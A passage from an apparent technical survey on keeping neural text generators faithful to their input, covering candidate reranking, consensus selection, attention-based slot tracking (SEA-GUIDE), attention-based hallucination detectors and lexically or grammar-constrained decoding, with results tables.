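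The systems differ in many other ways, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to reranking. GONG is TGen with additional training by reinforcement learning, and its lead over TGen comes from that training, since both have the same kind of reranker. ZHAW1 and ZHAW2, which aren't in the table, both use the SC-LSTM, but ZHAW1 adds a classifier for training and reranking. The script found perfect coverage in only 70% of ZHAW1's outputs, compared with 76% of ZHAW2's, and crowd workers also found more errors in ZHAW1's. This could be because the classifier makes many mistakes or because of the change in training.

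Systems can also achieve good coverage without reranking. TUDA uses hand-written templates, and SHEFF1 explicitly decides which slot to express next. By the script's count, 93% of SHEFF1's outputs covered the input perfectly.

### When no candidate is right

A reranker can't output a text that the generator has not written. If each candidate is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n candidates is correct is

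1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.3 and n = 10, this is 97%. Real systems do worse than this, for two reasons.

The candidates in a beam often share their first words and differ only in details, such as "is near" and "is located near", so ten of them may offer little more choice than two. If the shared part contains an error, every candidate has it.

Second, some inputs are harder than others. Suppose p is 0.6 for half the inputs and 0 for the other half, perhaps because the harder inputs contain a combination of slots that the generator never learned to express. The average is still 0.3, but the chance of having a correct candidate among ten is only about 50%, and adding more candidates can't raise it above 50%. This happens even if the system draws every candidate independently.

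In an early experiment, the results of choosing among candidates depended heavily on the generator. *Stochastic Language Generation in Dialogue using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wen, Gašić and colleagues, 2015) compared a recurrent neural network with an older kind of generator that predicts each word from the few words before it. Each generator produced 20 candidates, and a reranker chose among them using the number of missing and redundant slots. The network's chosen texts had no errors in 1,848 slots, while the older generator's had about 48, even though the reranker was minimising the same errors that the researchers counted.

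In code generation research, pass@k is the share of tasks for which at least one of k programs is correct, and pass@1 is the share for which a single chosen program is correct. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) describes reranking as a way of turning pass@k into pass@1. Choosing is easier with programs because they can be run against tests. Free text has no such test, though checking it against an MR with a good slot matcher comes fairly close.

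More candidates also take more computation, because the generator has to produce each one and the judge has to check it. The user of a spoken dialogue system has to wait for both. When Wen and colleagues picked at random from the five best texts to vary the wording, they needed about 50 candidates instead of 20 to avoid slot errors. Harkous and colleagues also tried reranking after every word instead of only at the end. Accuracy improved negligibly, and the amount of computation grew with the length of the text.

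A larger pool also makes the judge more likely to accept a faulty text. Suppose that every candidate for some input is wrong, and that the judge accepts each wrong text with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts at least one is 41% with 5 candidates and over 99% with 50. So a system that keeps searching until the judge accepts a candidate will usually return a wrong text for such an input, when it should have returned nothing.

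Selection can also harm qualities that the judge does not measure. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested nine ways of choosing one of five answers from a language model. For one model on mathematics problems, choosing the answer that the model rated most likely to be correct raised accuracy by 4 points but lowered a measure of verifiability by 5 points.

### Choosing among samples from a language model

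Large language models usually write by sampling, so it is easy to get several different outputs, but telling which is best remains difficult. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) notes that a model asked to verify its own output in an unfamiliar domain is likely to fail, and instead uses a few worked examples to guide the choice. Choosing one of five answers this way gave an average relative gain of 8.2% over a random choice. However, the tasks did not test faithfulness to a source.

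*EviGen* (2026) trains a verifier on artificially corrupted examples and uses it to rank explanations that a model has written about patients' records. A language model judge rated 42% of the lowest-ranked explanations as faithful, compared with 54% of the others. But quality did not fall steadily from the first rank to the last. A verifier like this seems more useful for discarding the worst candidate than for finding the best one.

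Another method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, chooses the candidate that agrees best, on average, with other samples from the same model. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, combined this with a check against the source. For each article, their system samples 16 candidate summaries and 64 more for comparison. An entailment-based metric measures how well each candidate agrees with the 64, and another metric, FENICE, measures how well the article supports the candidate. The final score weights consensus at 75% and the source check at 25%.

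The table shows FIZZ results for news articles. FIZZ is a third metric that also compares a summary with its source. One column is for candidates from sampling, and the other is for candidates from a form of beam search that encourages variety.

| Choice of summary | Sampling | Diverse beam search |
|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 39.4 | 68.4 |
| Source check only | 55.8 | 68.9 |
| Consensus only | 47.3 | 60.6 |
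| Both | 52.4 | 65.9 |
| Best possible choice | 84.2 | 92.7 |

Reranking helped a lot with sampled candidates, but even the best reranked choice scored well below beam search output without reranking, so variety has a drawback if it makes the average candidate worse. The last row suggests that far better candidates were usually available, though it overstates this, because picking the highest score on an imperfect metric also favors candidates that the metric overrates.

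Adding consensus to the source check worsened the results as measured by FIZZ but improved them on the entailment metric that defines the consensus. With sampling, the entailment score was 6.0 for the source check alone and 10.4 for both. FIZZ and FENICE work on similar principles, so this looks like the metric interference that Pombal and colleagues found in translation. The human evaluation is better evidence, and people preferred the combined system's summaries to those of other systems. However, the method takes a lot of computation, with 80 summaries and 1,024 comparisons between summaries for each article.

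Consensus should work better against additions than against omissions. Invented details tend to vary from sample to sample, so a text that calls Cotto family-friendly will get little support if the other samples don't. But if 70% of the samples leave out the price, consensus favours leaving it out. If a generator tends to omit something systematically, only comparing the candidates with the input can help.

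Selection can also combine parts of different candidates. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, split several summaries into sentences and build a new summary from the best of them. Their method scores each sentence for relevance and support from the source, penalises overlap between sentences, and arranges the chosen sentences to follow the order of the source. This can work even when every candidate contains an error, provided the errors are in different sentences. On collections of news articles, the method raised the score of summaries by Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model, from 68.5 to 95.1 on FaithLens, the detector of Si and colleagues. Human judges also found the summaries more consistent with the source, but slightly less coherent.

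The method would need a stricter goal for restaurant texts. Its score rewards relevant sentences but doesn't require them to cover everything, because a summary may leave facts out. A version for meaning representations would have to find sentences that together express every slot once, and two-sentence texts offer few combinations.

If none of the candidates is right, the system has to write a new one. *XQDT* (2026) gives a language model the RDF triples, its earlier text and a verifier's feedback, and asks for a complete revision. It prompts the model to check the feedback against the triples, and not to add a supposedly missing fact that the text already expresses. The model may then catch the kind of verifier mistake that reversed TGen's choice in the Cotto example. But the revision can contain new errors, so it needs to be checked too.

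## Can a model's own attention reveal what it left out?

Rerankers usually judge candidates with a trained classifier or hand-written patterns. Juraska and Walker use the generator's own attention weights instead. Their method, SEA-GUIDE (semantic attention-guided decoding), works with an ordinary fine-tuned encoder-decoder model and needs no extra training, labels or patterns. During beam search, SEA-GUIDE records which input tokens the decoder attends to and infers which slots each candidate has expressed. It then picks the candidate with the fewest inferred errors.

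The weights come from cross-attention, which the decoder uses to access the encoded input. T5-small's decoder has six layers with eight attention heads each, so it computes 48 cross-attention weights for every input token at every step. Most are hard to interpret, and the method depends on finding the few that track slots.

### Three patterns in the weights

Juraska and Walker plotted the weights of small T5 and BART models for many inputs from ViGGO, the video game dataset. They found the same three patterns in both:

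- **Verbatim mentions.** In the first layer, the decoder attends to the input token that it has just copied. After "What is it about third", one head puts an extremely high weight on "third" in the input, and the next word is "person".
- **Paraphrased mentions.** In higher layers, the weights shift towards content that is about to appear. For a game with the rating "poor", the weight on "poor" is high just before the decoder writes the first part of "distasteful". In the top layers, the weights often spread over several slots that could all come next, so SEA-GUIDE uses only the lower half of the layers for this pattern.
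- **Unexpressed slots.** When the decoder is about to stop, it sometimes still attends to a slot that is missing from the text.

Each pattern has its own component, which compares a weight with a threshold. All three take the highest weight among the heads.

| Component | Layers | Threshold | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | First only | 0.9 | Records a mention permanently |
| Paraphrased | Average of the lower half | 0.4 for T5-small, 0.3 for BART-base | Records a mention tentatively |
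| Unexpressed | Average of all | 0.1 | Deletes a tentative mention |

A program splits the MR into slots beforehand, so it knows which slot each input token belongs to. For yes-or-no slots, it tracks the slot's name instead of its value, because most of the attention weight falls on the name. The third component acts only when the end token is the most probable next token, because a missing slot could still appear before then.

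One of Juraska and Walker's examples from T5-small shows how the components interact. The MR lists Xbox as a platform and indicates that the game has a multiplayer mode. The output is a question that starts "Since you're into multiplayer games" and never mentions Xbox.

1. After "Since you're", the weight on "Xbox" is high. The text could have continued with "an Xbox fan", but the decoder writes "into".
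2. After "multiplayer games", the weight on "Xbox" is high again, since "on Xbox" would fit here. The decoder again writes something else.
3. At either point, depending on the threshold, the second component may wrongly record the platform as a paraphrased mention.
4. After the question mark, the end token is the most probable next token. "Xbox" still has a high weight and no other slot does, so the third component deletes the record.

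The platform now counts as missing, so a complete candidate will rank above this one. If the text had contained the word "Xbox", the first component would have permanently marked the platform as mentioned, and the attention at the end would have made no difference. When candidates tie for the fewest errors, SEA-GUIDE picks the one with the highest length-weighted log-probability.

### How many errors it removes

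The table compares slot error rates for three ways of choosing among ten beam search candidates: by probability alone, with SEA-GUIDE, and with Juraska and Walker's hand-written slot aligner.

| Dataset | Model | Probability alone | SEA-GUIDE | Slot aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | T5-small | 2.85% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| E2E | BART-base | 3.39% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| E2E | T5-base | 3.94% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
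| MultiWOZ | T5-small | 1.06% | 0.60% | 0.41% |
| MultiWOZ | BART-base | 1.12% | 0.63% | 0.40% |
| ViGGO | T5-small | 0.95% | 0.49% | 0.24% |
| ViGGO | T5-base | 0.66% | 0.46% | 0.19% |
| ViGGO | BART-large | 1.78% | 1.41% | 0.27% |

On E2E, SEA-GUIDE removed about 98% of the errors, including those that beam search had added. On the other two datasets, it removed between a fifth and a half. BLEU scores stayed about the same or rose slightly.

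The last column is a lower bound, because the slot aligner both selected and graded the outputs. SEA-GUIDE's figures are less circular, because it doesn't use the aligner to select outputs. However, Juraska and Walker tuned its thresholds using the aligner's error rate on ViGGO. E2E and MultiWOZ are therefore the better test, and SEA-GUIDE reduced errors on both without new tuning.

For BART-base on ViGGO, they also switched the components on one at a time:

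| Components | SER | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (beam search) | 2.04% | 54.3 |
| Verbatim | 0.91% | Below 54 |
| Verbatim and paraphrased | 1.39% | Above 54.5 |
| All three | 1.09% | Almost unchanged |

The first component alone gave the fewest errors but the lowest BLEU score, because it treats every paraphrase as an omission and so favours texts that copy the input word for word. The second component recognises paraphrases, but it also gives credit for slots that the decoder attended to without mentioning. The third removes some of this false credit. With T5-small, however, the second component both raised BLEU and lowered the error rate, and the third had a negligible effect.

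More candidates help only up to a point. On ViGGO, going from five to ten candidates reduced errors, but going to twenty helped little with BART-base and hardly at all with T5-small. On E2E, plain beam search made many more errors as the beam grew, while SEA-GUIDE made about as many errors as the slot aligner at every beam size.

On a GPU, SEA-GUIDE took 11–18% longer than beam search followed by the slot aligner. The aligner added at least 11% to the time for plain beam search, so SEA-GUIDE took at least 23% longer than plain beam search. On a CPU, it was no slower than the aligner. The extra time seems modest, given that SEA-GUIDE avoids the dozens of hours it took to write the aligner's rules.

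### Is the model aware of the omission?

Juraska and Walker take the Xbox example as a sign that the model "is aware that it omitted that slot". They think the model was just more confident about ending the text than about mentioning the platform after a question mark.

A high weight on "Xbox" shows only that its vector made up a large share of the weighted average that the decoder used at that step. "Xbox" also had a high weight at two earlier steps, where naming the platform was simply one possible way to continue the text, and the same may be true of the last step.

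The ablation only modestly supports the claim. The third component lowered BART-base's error rate by 0.3 points and made almost no difference to T5-small, the model in the Xbox example. If attention at the end reliably marked omissions, this component should have removed many errors.

A longer debate concerns whether attention weights explain a model's output at all. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that they generally don't. They trained LSTM networks with attention on tasks such as classifying movie reviews. If the weights explained the output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is removed. For movie reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and this measure was only about 0.3. Jain and Wallace also often found very different weights that led to almost the same output.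 In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but shifting the weight to other words, including "was", left the prediction essentially unchanged.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation result but objected to the second test. Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce the altered weights. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different weights, they could not get the weights to differ as much as Jain and Wallace had.

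Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the original attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. For detecting diabetes from hospital notes, this network reached an F1 of 0.75 with the original weights, 0.70 with weights it learned itself, and 0.50 with weights from a network trained to produce different ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter. They conclude that attention can explain an output without being the only possible explanation.

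Neither study tested models that generate text. Research on translation is closer to SEA-GUIDE because it examines cross-attention. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that replacing the cross-attention weights often made translations much worse, so the weights affect the output.

But a high weight doesn't always mean a large contribution. The decoder multiplies each weight by a vector for that token, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that some of these vectors are close to zero. In their German-to-English models, these were the vectors for the end marker or the final full stop of the source sentence. The decoder puts its weight there, and so takes almost nothing from the source, when the next word follows mainly from the text so far, as "gentlemen"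 follows from "ladies and". They still defend cross-attention as a way to interpret translation models, since even these weights show when the decoder relies on the source. SEA-GUIDE avoids part of the problem by ignoring the separators between slots, but it doesn't check how large the vectors are.

*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025), a study of speech recognition and translation, describes cross-attention as an "informative but incomplete" guide to which input matters. Attention only partly matched measured importance, even when the researchers measured the importance of the encoder's output directly. The mismatch is therefore not entirely due to the encoder mixing information from different parts of the input before passing it to the decoder.

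*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why attention should be used for this purpose when other methods measure the importance of input tokens directly. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) offers one such method for translation, which calculates how much each source token changes the score of the next word. The practical reason for using attention in SEA-GUIDE is that the model already computes the weights.

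SEA-GUIDE only needs attention weights to coincide with mentions often enough to rank candidates, whether or not they explain the model's output. The error rates show that they coincide often enough. Saying that the model is aware of what it left out is a much stronger claim. One test would be to block attention to the platform at the last step and see whether the end token becomes more probable, but Juraska and Walker don't report doing this.

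Some omissions may also begin in the encoder, before decoding starts. *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* looked for traces of omitted entities in the encoder's output by replacing one input entity with an "unknown" token and measuring how much the encoding changed. For BART, replacing an omitted entity changed the encoding less than replacing a mentioned one in 68% of cases, where chance would give 50%. For T5, the figure was 89%, though the automatic labels were less reliable. The encoder apparently passes on a weaker signal for entities that the text will omit.

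If so, the decoder has less to attend to, and a different decoding method may not help. The same study compared greedy decoding, beam search and two forms of sampling on 500 inputs. For any two methods, the entities that both omitted made up 53–63%, on average, of those that either omitted. These results are correlations, as the researchers acknowledge, and the inputs were RDF triples. They still suggest that in some cases the model lost information about an entity early on, which would make it hard for the model to detect the omission at the end.

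### Errors that leave no trace in the weights

SEA-GUIDE's most common mistake is accepting a yes-or-no slot with the wrong value. One MR describes RollerCoaster Tycoon as available on Linux but not on Steam or Mac. The model wrote "It is not available on Steam, Linux, or Mac", and SEA-GUIDE found no error because the text mentions all three slots. The decoder's attention to the "yes" or "no" often stays low throughout generation, so the weights may contain no usable sign of the mistake.

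Because SEA-GUIDE tracks only the name of a yes-or-no slot, one of its apparent successes is less impressive. For the game that was not on Steam, it correctly accepted "I really wish it was available on Steam", which the slot aligner had marked as an error, but it might also have accepted a text that said the game was on Steam. The E2E dataset has just one yes-or-no slot, familyFriendly, which may partly explain why SEA-GUIDE does so well there.

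Repetitions are also difficult to detect from attention weights, because the decoder often attends to the same input token at several separate steps even when it mentions the slot only once.

SEA-GUIDE can't detect additions that have nothing to do with the input. Juraska and Walker see no reason to expect a predictable cross-attention pattern when the decoder writes such content. SEA-GUIDE would find no errors in a text that expresses all seven of Cotto's slots and also calls it family-friendly.

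### Models without cross-attention

Most current large language models are decoder-only, so they have no cross-attention and process the MR and their own text as a single sequence. Each new token divides its attention among the instructions, the MR and the text so far, which would probably make SEA-GUIDE's patterns less distinct. After writing "riverside", for example, the model could attend to the word in its own text instead of the one in the MR.

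Researchers have instead measured how much attention goes to the input as a whole. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, calculate a lookback ratio for every attention head:

lookback ratio = A(input) / (A(input) + A(text))

Here A(input) is the average weight on an input token, and A(text) is the average weight on a token the model has already written. Suppose the input has 100 tokens, the text so far has 10, and a head puts 80% of its weight on the input. Then A(input) is 0.008 and A(text) is 0.02, so the ratio A(input) / (A(input) + A(text)) is 0.29. Even though most of the weight is on the input, a token of the text gets more weight on average than an input token.

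LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the main model in the study, has 1,024 heads, so it produces 1,024 ratios per token. A simple classifier averages each head's ratio over a passage and predicts whether the input supports the passage. More attention to the input meant a passage was more likely to be faithful for some heads and less likely for others, and the classifier needed both kinds of head.

The classifier worked well on passages that were either wholly faithful or wholly unfaithful. After training on question answering, it scored an AUROC of 85.3 on summaries (50 is chance and 100 is perfect). On windows of eight tokens, which are closer to what a decoder has to evaluate, it scored only 66.1. Classifiers that used the model's hidden states instead of its attention scored 58.3 or less.

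Chuang and colleagues also used the classifier during generation. The model samples eight continuations of eight tokens each, the classifier picks the one most likely to be faithful, and the process repeats. The classifier can't choose between single tokens, because the model computes its attention before it picks the next token, so every candidate has the same attention ratios.

On 1,000 news articles, greedy decoding produced 510 summaries with unsupported content, while decoding guided by the lookback classifier produced 414. Sampling alone doesn't explain the drop, since the same procedure with hidden-state classifiers brought no improvement. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and graded the summaries, which could inflate the result, although people agreed with 97% of its judgments in a small check. An entailment model did equally well in place of the lookback classifier, but it was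 trained on about 731,000 examples, whereas the lookback classifier needed only about 1,000.

*What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) uses "lookback ratio" differently, to mean the share of attention that goes to all earlier tokens, without separating the input from the model's own text. The study combines this ratio with a measure of how concentrated the attention is, on the idea that focusing on too few tokens may also lead to hallucination.

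A classifier trained on one model's heads doesn't easily transfer to another model. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same hallucinated token, the lookback ratios of heads in matching positions had a correlation of 0.04. Their detector, LEMON, is a neural network whose predictions don't depend on the order of the heads within a layer. For each of six language models, they trained LEMON on the other five and tested it on that one, using question answering, summarisation and data-to-text generation. On the same scale as before, LEMON averaged 69.4. The lookback classifier averaged 51.5, about chance, and a method based only on the probabilities of the output tokens averaged 59.8.

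LEMON also uses those token probabilities, but it still averaged 65.6 without them, so attention does carry a signal that transfers between models. LEMON adds 6–8% to generation time, mostly from extracting the attention weights. A score of 69.4 is still far from reliable, because it means LEMON ranks a random hallucinated token and a random faithful one in the wrong order about 30% of the time.

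These detectors complement SEA-GUIDE, since they detect unsupported content and don't track individual slots. Because LEMON gives a score after every token, Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tried stopping generation once a hallucination seemed likely and showing the user only the text before it. This can suit a long answer, where the first part is useful by itself. In a restaurant description, stopping at "family-friendly" would avoid one addition but omit every slot not yet mentioned.

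## Can a decoder be forbidden to omit or invent content?

Constrained decoding applies a rule during the search, whereas rerankers, including SEA-GUIDE, look for errors in finished texts. The decoder drops any partial text that has broken the rule and can't end a text until it satisfies the rule. The rule has to be something a program can check after every token, such as the presence of a word or the order of labels.

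### Forcing required words into the text

The simplest rule is a list of words and phrases that the output must contain. Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, introduced such a method for translation, where a user may insist on a particular term. Suppose that we require "riverside" and "The Portland Arms", which make up four tokens. Grid beam search then keeps five beams instead of one, for partial texts with zero, one, two, three or four of the required tokens. A partial text can grow in three ways:

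1. It takes any token from the model's distribution and stays at the same level.
2. It starts a required phrase that it hasn't used yet, such as "The", and moves up one level.
3. If it is partway through a required phrase, it takes the next token, "Portland", and moves up one level.

Only texts at the top level can finish. The separate beams matter because a text that has just added an awkward word usually has a lower probability than one that hasn't, and would drop out of a single beam.

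Five beams take about five times as much computation as one. In *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, Post and Vilar (2018) avoid this by dividing one fixed-size beam among the levels. When a level has too few candidates to fill its share, its spare places go to neighbouring levels. The table compares this method with grid beam search and with constrained beam search, which keeps a separate beam for every subset of the required tokens. Its figures are for a beam size of 10 and seven required tokens.

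| Method | Partial texts kept at each step |
|---|---|
| Constrained beam search | 10 × 2⁷ = 1,280 |
| Grid beam search | 10 × (7 + 1) = 80 |
| Dynamic beam allocation | 10 |

In Post and Vilar's experiments, dynamic beam allocation took about 0.6 seconds per sentence however many words they required, roughly three times as long as ordinary decoding. It usually put the required words in sensible places, and their positions in the output had a correlation of 0.82 with their positions in the human translation. But a beam of 10 has few places to divide among many requirements, and with a beam of 5 and four random required words, BLEU fell below that of ordinary decoding. The decoder also has to use required words that don't fit. When Post and Vilar required "weak" in a translation where it made no sense, the decoder put it in a haphazard position.

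*Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (Papay and Klinger, 2026) examines another weakness of grid beam search. Partial texts at the same level have used the same number of required tokens, but not necessarily the same ones. A text that has used a common word therefore usually outscores one that has used a rare name, so the search tends to leave the rare name until the end, where it may fit badly. To correct this, Papay and Klinger lower each partial text's score according to how improbable its remaining required words are.

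They tested this by requiring five random words in each of 1,000 one-sentence stories. The average negative log-probability of the stories (lower is better) was 60.8 with grid beam search, 60.5 with the remedy and 58.4 with constrained beam search. The remedy closed only about a seventh of the gap between the two searches, but it took hardly any more time than grid beam search, while constrained beam search took twice as long. In a second test, with related words and a larger model, the remedy beat grid beam search by more than a point.

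### Alternatives and forbidden words

A restaurant text can express a price of less than £20 in several ways, and requiring one of them excludes the rest. Lu, West and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroLogic Decoding*, allow rules with alternatives and prohibitions. Part of the rule for Cotto could be:

(cheap OR inexpensive OR less than £20) AND (riverside OR by the river) AND NOT family-friendly

Each part joined by AND is a clause. At every step, the decoder does three things:

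1. It discards partial texts that contain a forbidden word, but not those that still lack a required one.
2. It keeps the remaining texts that rank high enough in both probability and number of satisfied clauses.
3. It groups these by which clauses they have satisfied for good, and fills the beam by taking the best text from each group in turn. A text that has used a rare name therefore doesn't have to beat every text that has used an easy word.

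The decoder takes the texts that satisfy the most clauses and returns the most probable of them, so its output can still miss some clauses. Adding clauses doesn't increase the number of calls to the model.

CommonGen, a dataset for testing such methods, asks for a sentence that uses a few given concepts, such as dog, frisbee, catch and throw. Lu and colleagues compared four decoding methods with the same fine-tuned GPT-2 model:

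| Decoding method | Concepts used | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 82.2% | 24.7 |
| Grid beam search | 97.2% | 16.8 |
| Dynamic beam allocation | 97.4% | 18.6 |
| NeuroLogic | 97.7% | 26.7 |

All three constrained methods used nearly all the concepts, but only NeuroLogic did so without making the sentences less like human ones. Part of its advantage may come from accepting any form of a word. Lu and colleagues say the two older methods can't handle alternatives, so those methods may have had to use "catch" where "catches" would fit.

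Lu and colleagues had NeuroLogic generate recipes, requiring every listed ingredient and forbidding all others in the dataset. The share of listed ingredients used rose from 86.5% with beam search to 95.8% with NeuroLogic. Extra ingredients, as a percentage of the number listed, fell from 14.3% to 0.6%. The researchers presumably counted ingredients with much the same word lists they gave the decoder, which would favour NeuroLogic.

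They also tried a GPT-2 model that was not trained on the hotel and restaurant dialogues of Wen and colleagues. With NeuroLogic, it scored 94.8 BLEU for restaurants and 90.8 for hotels, compared with 90.6 and 92.4 for the best trained systems. The rule required one fixed phrase for each fact, such as "doesn't accept credit cards". This keeps the negation attached to the fact, but it also decides the wording, much as a template would.

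### A false sentence with all the right words

Suppose that the rule for Cotto requires the name, "riverside", "The Portland Arms", "coffee shop", "English", "less than £20" and "low". This text satisfies it:

Cotto is a coffee shop near The Portland Arms, but not in the riverside area. It serves English food for less than £20 and has a high customer rating.

All seven strings are there, but the area and the rating are wrong. Requiring the phrase "low customer rating" would prevent the rating error, but it would also exclude "poorly rated" unless someone had listed that as an alternative. Forbidding "high" would rule out a harmless mention of the high street. A list of forbidden words, like a slot matcher, covers only the additions that someone anticipated.

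### Brackets that have to match the input

Balakrishnan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Decoding for Neural NLG from Compositional Representations in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, constrain labels instead of words. Their generator, an LSTM-based sequence-to-sequence model with attention, writes labelled brackets around the words to mark what each part of the text expresses. The input is a tree. Its lowest nodes are slots, and above them are acts such as INFORM and relations such as CONTRAST, which calls for a "but" or something similar. In their example, the tree has two branches:

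- INFORM, with one child: the restaurant's name
- CONTRAST, with two children: an expensive price range and a high customer rating

The decoder uses beam search and checks every bracket against this tree. It rejects an opening bracket unless the current node has an unused child with that label. It rejects a closing bracket until the text has covered all the current node's children, and the end token until the text has covered the whole tree. It always allows ordinary words. The table shows one possible path of the search.

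| Next step | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open INFORM | Yes | The tree starts with this node. |
| Open the name, write it and close it | Yes | The name is a child of INFORM. |
| Write "is" | Yes | The rules ignore ordinary words. |
| Open the rating | No | INFORM has no such child. |
| Close INFORM | Yes | The text has covered its only child. |
| End the text | No | CONTRAST is still missing. |
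| Open CONTRAST, then open the price, write "expensive" and close the price | Yes | The price is a child of CONTRAST. |
| Close CONTRAST | No | The rating is still missing. |
| Write "but", open the rating, write "highly rated" and close the rating | Yes | The rating is the other child. |
| Close CONTRAST and end the text | Yes | Nothing is missing. |

In the result, the restaurant is expensive but highly rated. The rating could also have come before the price, since the children of CONTRAST can appear in either order. The refusal in the fourth row rules out "is highly rated and expensive", which has the same facts but no contrast. The rules therefore require the output to preserve the contrast as well as the facts.

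The opening rule stops an addition as soon as its bracket appears. The closing rule often catches an omission well before the end of the text, because each group of slots has its own closing bracket.

In longer texts, two parts of a weather report may share a date. Repeating it would sound clumsy, so the decoder accepts one mention for both. If the tree has several INFORM nodes, an opening bracket may not show which one the text is expressing. The decoder tracks every possible match and drops those that later brackets rule out. It rejects a bracket only when no match would be left.

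### What the constraint added

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on E2E and on a new dataset of 33,493 weather responses. Annotators labelled the weather texts by hand, while automatic tools produced the trees for E2E. The researchers also removed from each input anything the human-written text left out, so that kind of noise should matter less here.

In the table, tree accuracy is the share of outputs whose brackets match the input. Human judges compared each text with a human-written one to decide whether it was correct. The hard cases are E2E texts with a "but", and weather texts with a contrast, a justification or a new combination of content.

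| Measure | Flat input | Trees | Trees with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree accuracy, E2E | – | 94.86% | 99.25% |
| Tree accuracy, weather | – | 92.5% | 96.92% |
| Correct, E2E | 63.85% | 83.85% | 85.89% |
| Correct, weather | 77.09% | 87.61% | 91.82% |
| Correct on hard cases, E2E | 30.87% | 54.35% | 66.09% |
| Correct on hard cases, weather | 79.04% | 85.97% | 93.44% |

The last two columns differ only in decoding, so they show the effect of the constraint. The constraint helped most on the hard cases, where it removed about a quarter of the remaining errors on E2E and about half on weather. The effect of switching from flat input to trees is harder to interpret, because a flat input doesn't indicate where to draw a contrast, yet judges could mark a text wrong for lacking one.

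On the full E2E test set, correctness rose by 2 points, less than half the gain in tree accuracy. Balakrishnan and colleagues looked at 35 texts on which the judges' ratings and tree accuracy differed. In 22 of them, the automatically produced tree lacked information that was in the human-written text, and in 6 the judges were confused. The other 7 were model errors that tree accuracy had missed.

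These results exclude inputs for which the constrained decoder found no valid output, about 1.5% of the weather test set. Counting those inputs as failures would lower tree accuracy with constraints from 96.9% to about 95.5%. A real system would also need some other way to answer the user in those cases.

Reranking takes less computation and uses the same brackets to pick a candidate with the right tree after ordinary beam search finishes. It reached a tree accuracy of 97.6% on E2E and 95.4% on weather, nearly two-thirds of what the constraint gained. The constraint can do better because it removes candidates from the beam as soon as they break a rule, which makes room for other texts.

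### Facts without brackets, and brackets with the wrong facts

The decoder never checks the words themselves, so the model can express a forbidden fact without opening a bracket for it. If the input for Cotto has no slot about families, the decoder blocks the familyFriendly bracket but allows "where children are welcome" as unlabelled text. Balakrishnan and colleagues saw such additions especially with unusual inputs. The constraint might even make them more likely, since blocking the bracket leaves the unlabelled wording as the easiest way to continue, but the researchers didn't test this.

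The model can also put the wrong words inside the right bracket. For example, a bracket labelled "riverside" may contain "in the city centre", and the tree will still match.

To catch additions, Balakrishnan and colleagues trained a second network to label the slots in the finished text, and discarded outputs in which it detected unsupported content. Among the remaining outputs, correctness rose from 85.9% to 87.4% on E2E and from 91.8% to 93.8% on weather. Most of the errors remained, and the filter leaves the system with no output for some inputs it would otherwise have gotten wrong.

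The constrained decoder also got stuck repeating a word, as in "will be be be", in most of the weather cases without a valid output. Balakrishnan and colleagues suspect that this happens because the constraints prevent the model from stopping when it otherwise would. If nearly all the probability is on the end token and the decoder blocks it, only very improbable tokens remain.

Older grammar-based generators don't have the problem of unlabelled facts. Each word or phrase in their grammar is paired with the meaning it expresses, so the generator can use "family-friendly" only if the input contains that meaning. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that such systems can prevent hallucination entirely. But someone has to write the grammar, and the texts can use only the wordings it contains. The neural decoder tracks meaning as these systems do, but a network chooses the words, and the remaining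 additions and wrong values come from those choices.

### How masking distorts the model's probabilities

Many current systems apply the same idea to large language models. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the usual procedure. A parser reads the text so far and lists the tokens that the grammar allows next. The decoder masks all other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, then scales up the allowed tokens' probabilities to sum to 1.

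Masking guarantees a valid output but can make the wrong valid outputs common. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, illustrate this with a small grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit binary string that starts with 1. There are 17 such strings. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, work through the case in which the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step. All 32 five-digit strings then have a probability of 1/32, so if the model had to choose only among the valid ones, each should have a probability of 1/17, or about 6%. Masking gives a different result:

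1. Both digits are valid at the first step, so the decoder picks 0 half the time.
2. After a 0, only 00000 is possible. The mask removes 1 at each of the other four steps, and the decoder has to write 0.

The decoder therefore produces 00000 half the time. In general, let αₜ be the total probability of the valid tokens at step t. Masking divides by αₜ at every step, so a text comes out with the probability

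P(text) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T)

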